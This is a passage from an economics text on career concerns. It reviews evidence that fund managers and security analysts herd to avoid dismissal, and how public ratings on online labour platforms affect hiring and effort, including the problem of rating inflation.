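Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 managers who ran an American share fund alone between 1992 and 1994. They counted managers as dismissed if they lost their fund and then either left the database or managed less money than before. This happened in 15.5 per cent of the yearly observations, though some of these managers must have left by choice.

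A return ten percentage points below average raised the chance of dismissal by about 7 points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by 14 points for a manager ten years younger. We would expect this difference if companies are still learning about young managers and have largely made up their minds about older ones. Chevalier and Ellison note that older managers may instead have become too entrenched to remove, or that companies may dismiss managers to please investors without believing that skill exists.

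The risk of dismissal also gave young managers a reason to avoid bold choices. It rose steeply as returns fell below the market, but good returns hardly reduced it. Suppose, for illustration, that a young manager has a 40 per cent chance of dismissal after trailing the market by ten points, 12 per cent after matching it and 8 per cent after beating it by ten. A manager who copies the market faces a 12 per cent risk. One who makes a bet equally likely to beat or trail the market by ten points faces an average risk of 24 per cent, even though the bet costs investors nothing on average.

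Young managers were also more likely to lose their position if the industries they invested in differed from those of similar funds, even after Chevalier and Ellison accounted for returns. Young managers accordingly took less risk unrelated to market movements than older managers did, and kept their portfolios closer to those of other funds.

Companies were more likely to remove young managers who stood out, so these dismissals should have left a more conventional group behind. This makes it more plausible that managers became bolder once their jobs were safer than that older managers were bolder only because bolder managers had survived earlier dismissals.

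In a model checked against data on American funds, *Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options* finds that short-term investments appeal particularly to new managers because they reveal skill sooner. A manager who turns out to be unskilled can limit the loss by leaving the industry, while a skilled one gains a reputation early. This finding and the finding that new managers avoid tests of their ability may both be right, since a manager can choose investments that pay off quickly and still avoid straying far from other funds. Together, they show that caution depends on what happens to those who fail, as it did for managers who could be hired only with a good reputation.

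### Analysts and the safety of the consensus

Security analysts forecast companies' earnings, so researchers can compare each forecast with actual earnings and with other analysts' forecasts. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, find that inexperienced analysts are more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts. The same is true for bold forecasts (those far from the consensus), even when accuracy is the same. Inexperienced analysts also stay closer to the consensus than experienced ones do.

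Like the study of fund managers, this study measures caution rather than effort. An analyst whose forecast is near the consensus may have spent weeks on the accounts or just looked up what everyone else had said. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, likewise find that analysts are more likely to be bold if they have more experience or have been more accurate in the past. But this may simply be because better analysts have more worth saying. The difference in dismissals found by Hong and colleagues is harder to explain that way, because they compared analysts who were equally accurate.

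An analyst's reputation also depends on who is judging. Investors want accurate forecasts, but a brokerage house that sells a company's shares may prefer optimistic ones. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, find that accurate analysts are more likely to move to a prestigious house. But among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus have better careers. When an analyst covers shares that their own house underwrote (handled the sale of), accuracy matters less for their career and optimism matters more.

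The analyst therefore serves clients who want different things, and the employer's wishes matter more where it has more to sell. Career concerns may be working here, in that analysts respond to what brings them better jobs, but investors who rely on the forecasts would be better off if that response were weaker.

### Public ratings on online platforms

A freelance translator who finds work through an online platform has something very like a shared record, because each client leaves a public rating that the next client reads before hiring. This doesn't help a translator who has no ratings yet, however, and the first client to hire one takes a risk that benefits later clients.

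Suppose half of new translators produce work worth 12 and half produce work worth 4, and any translator can earn 9 in another occupation. A newcomer's work is worth 8 on average, so a client who pays 9 expects to lose 1. But after one public job, everyone knows whether the translator is good. A good one can then earn 12, 3 more than in the other occupation. Since half are good, the first job raises a newcomer's later earnings by 1.5 on average, even if it leads to only one more job. A newcomer who could accept a fee of 8 would do so, losing 1 now to gain an average of 1.5 later. If the platform sets a minimum fee of 9, or newcomers can't afford the loss, nobody hires them and clients never find out which ones are good.

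For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), the economist Amanda Pallais hired 952 randomly chosen workers on an online platform and gave some a brief public evaluation and others a detailed one. Being hired improved workers' later employment, and detailed evaluations improved it further. Because the workers were chosen at random, the benefit of being hired can't be due to more able workers selecting themselves into the job.

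The experiment shows that clients use public records, and that lacking one keeps some people out of work. Career concerns can motivate effort only if clients respond to workers' records. But Pallais varied the records workers received, not how much they stood to gain from future ratings, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harder people work to earn good ratings.

#### When almost everyone gets top marks

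Ratings may also become less informative over time, as Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden describe in *Reputation Inflation*. Clients don't like to harm a worker, and a below-average rating does harm. They therefore feel pressure to give at least the average, which raises the average and puts more pressure on the next client. Filippas and his co-authors conclude that this makes ratings less effective.

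Generous ratings make it harder to judge a worker's productivity when some clients are more generous than others, and when both good and excellent workers get the maximum rating. If every client added the same half star, later clients could subtract it, just as they subtract expected effort.

Differences in how generously clients rate add noise to the ratings, so later clients give each rating less weight and the translator has less reason to work for a good one.

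The incentive to work hard is also weaker when most jobs get top marks. In the basic model, effort is 0.32 if clients learn only whether a job reached the expected level, which half of all jobs do. Effort falls to 0.11 if clients give top marks to all but the worst 5 per cent of jobs. Most translators can then be confident of a perfect score without trying harder, and that score barely improves their reputation. A long record makes up for some of this, because a few poor marks in a hundred jobs are more informative than one poor mark in three jobs.

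### Predictions that still need a test

The most basic prediction, that people do more of what outsiders can see when it will improve their later prospects, has the best support. It holds for students in a laboratory, professors and footballers. There is also good evidence that employers react more strongly to results from people they know less well. The evidence that effort falls at the end of a career is weaker. In Erfurt the fall was small and may have had more to do with returning favours, while the age difference among footballers could reflect injuries as well as fewer years left to benefit. Studies of chief executives' bonuses are only indirect evidence.

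The formula for the weight on output, which predicts how much effort falls as output becomes noisier, has been tested much less. Neither laboratory experiment included luck in output, and neither compared high uncertainty about productivity with near certainty. Experimenters could easily test the effect of noise by adding a random number to the worker's result. The field studies don't measure the private cost of effort, so they can't show whether young people work harder than is efficient or only harder than older people.

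The predictions about several clients are largely untested. Online platforms would be a good place to test them, because they can control what each client sees. A platform could show clients the whole record of some translators, but only their own past ratings of others. It could tell translators which arrangement applied to them and compare the work that followed. Under the theory, the shared record should make translators work harder when their clients want similar skills, and less hard when their clients want opposite ones.
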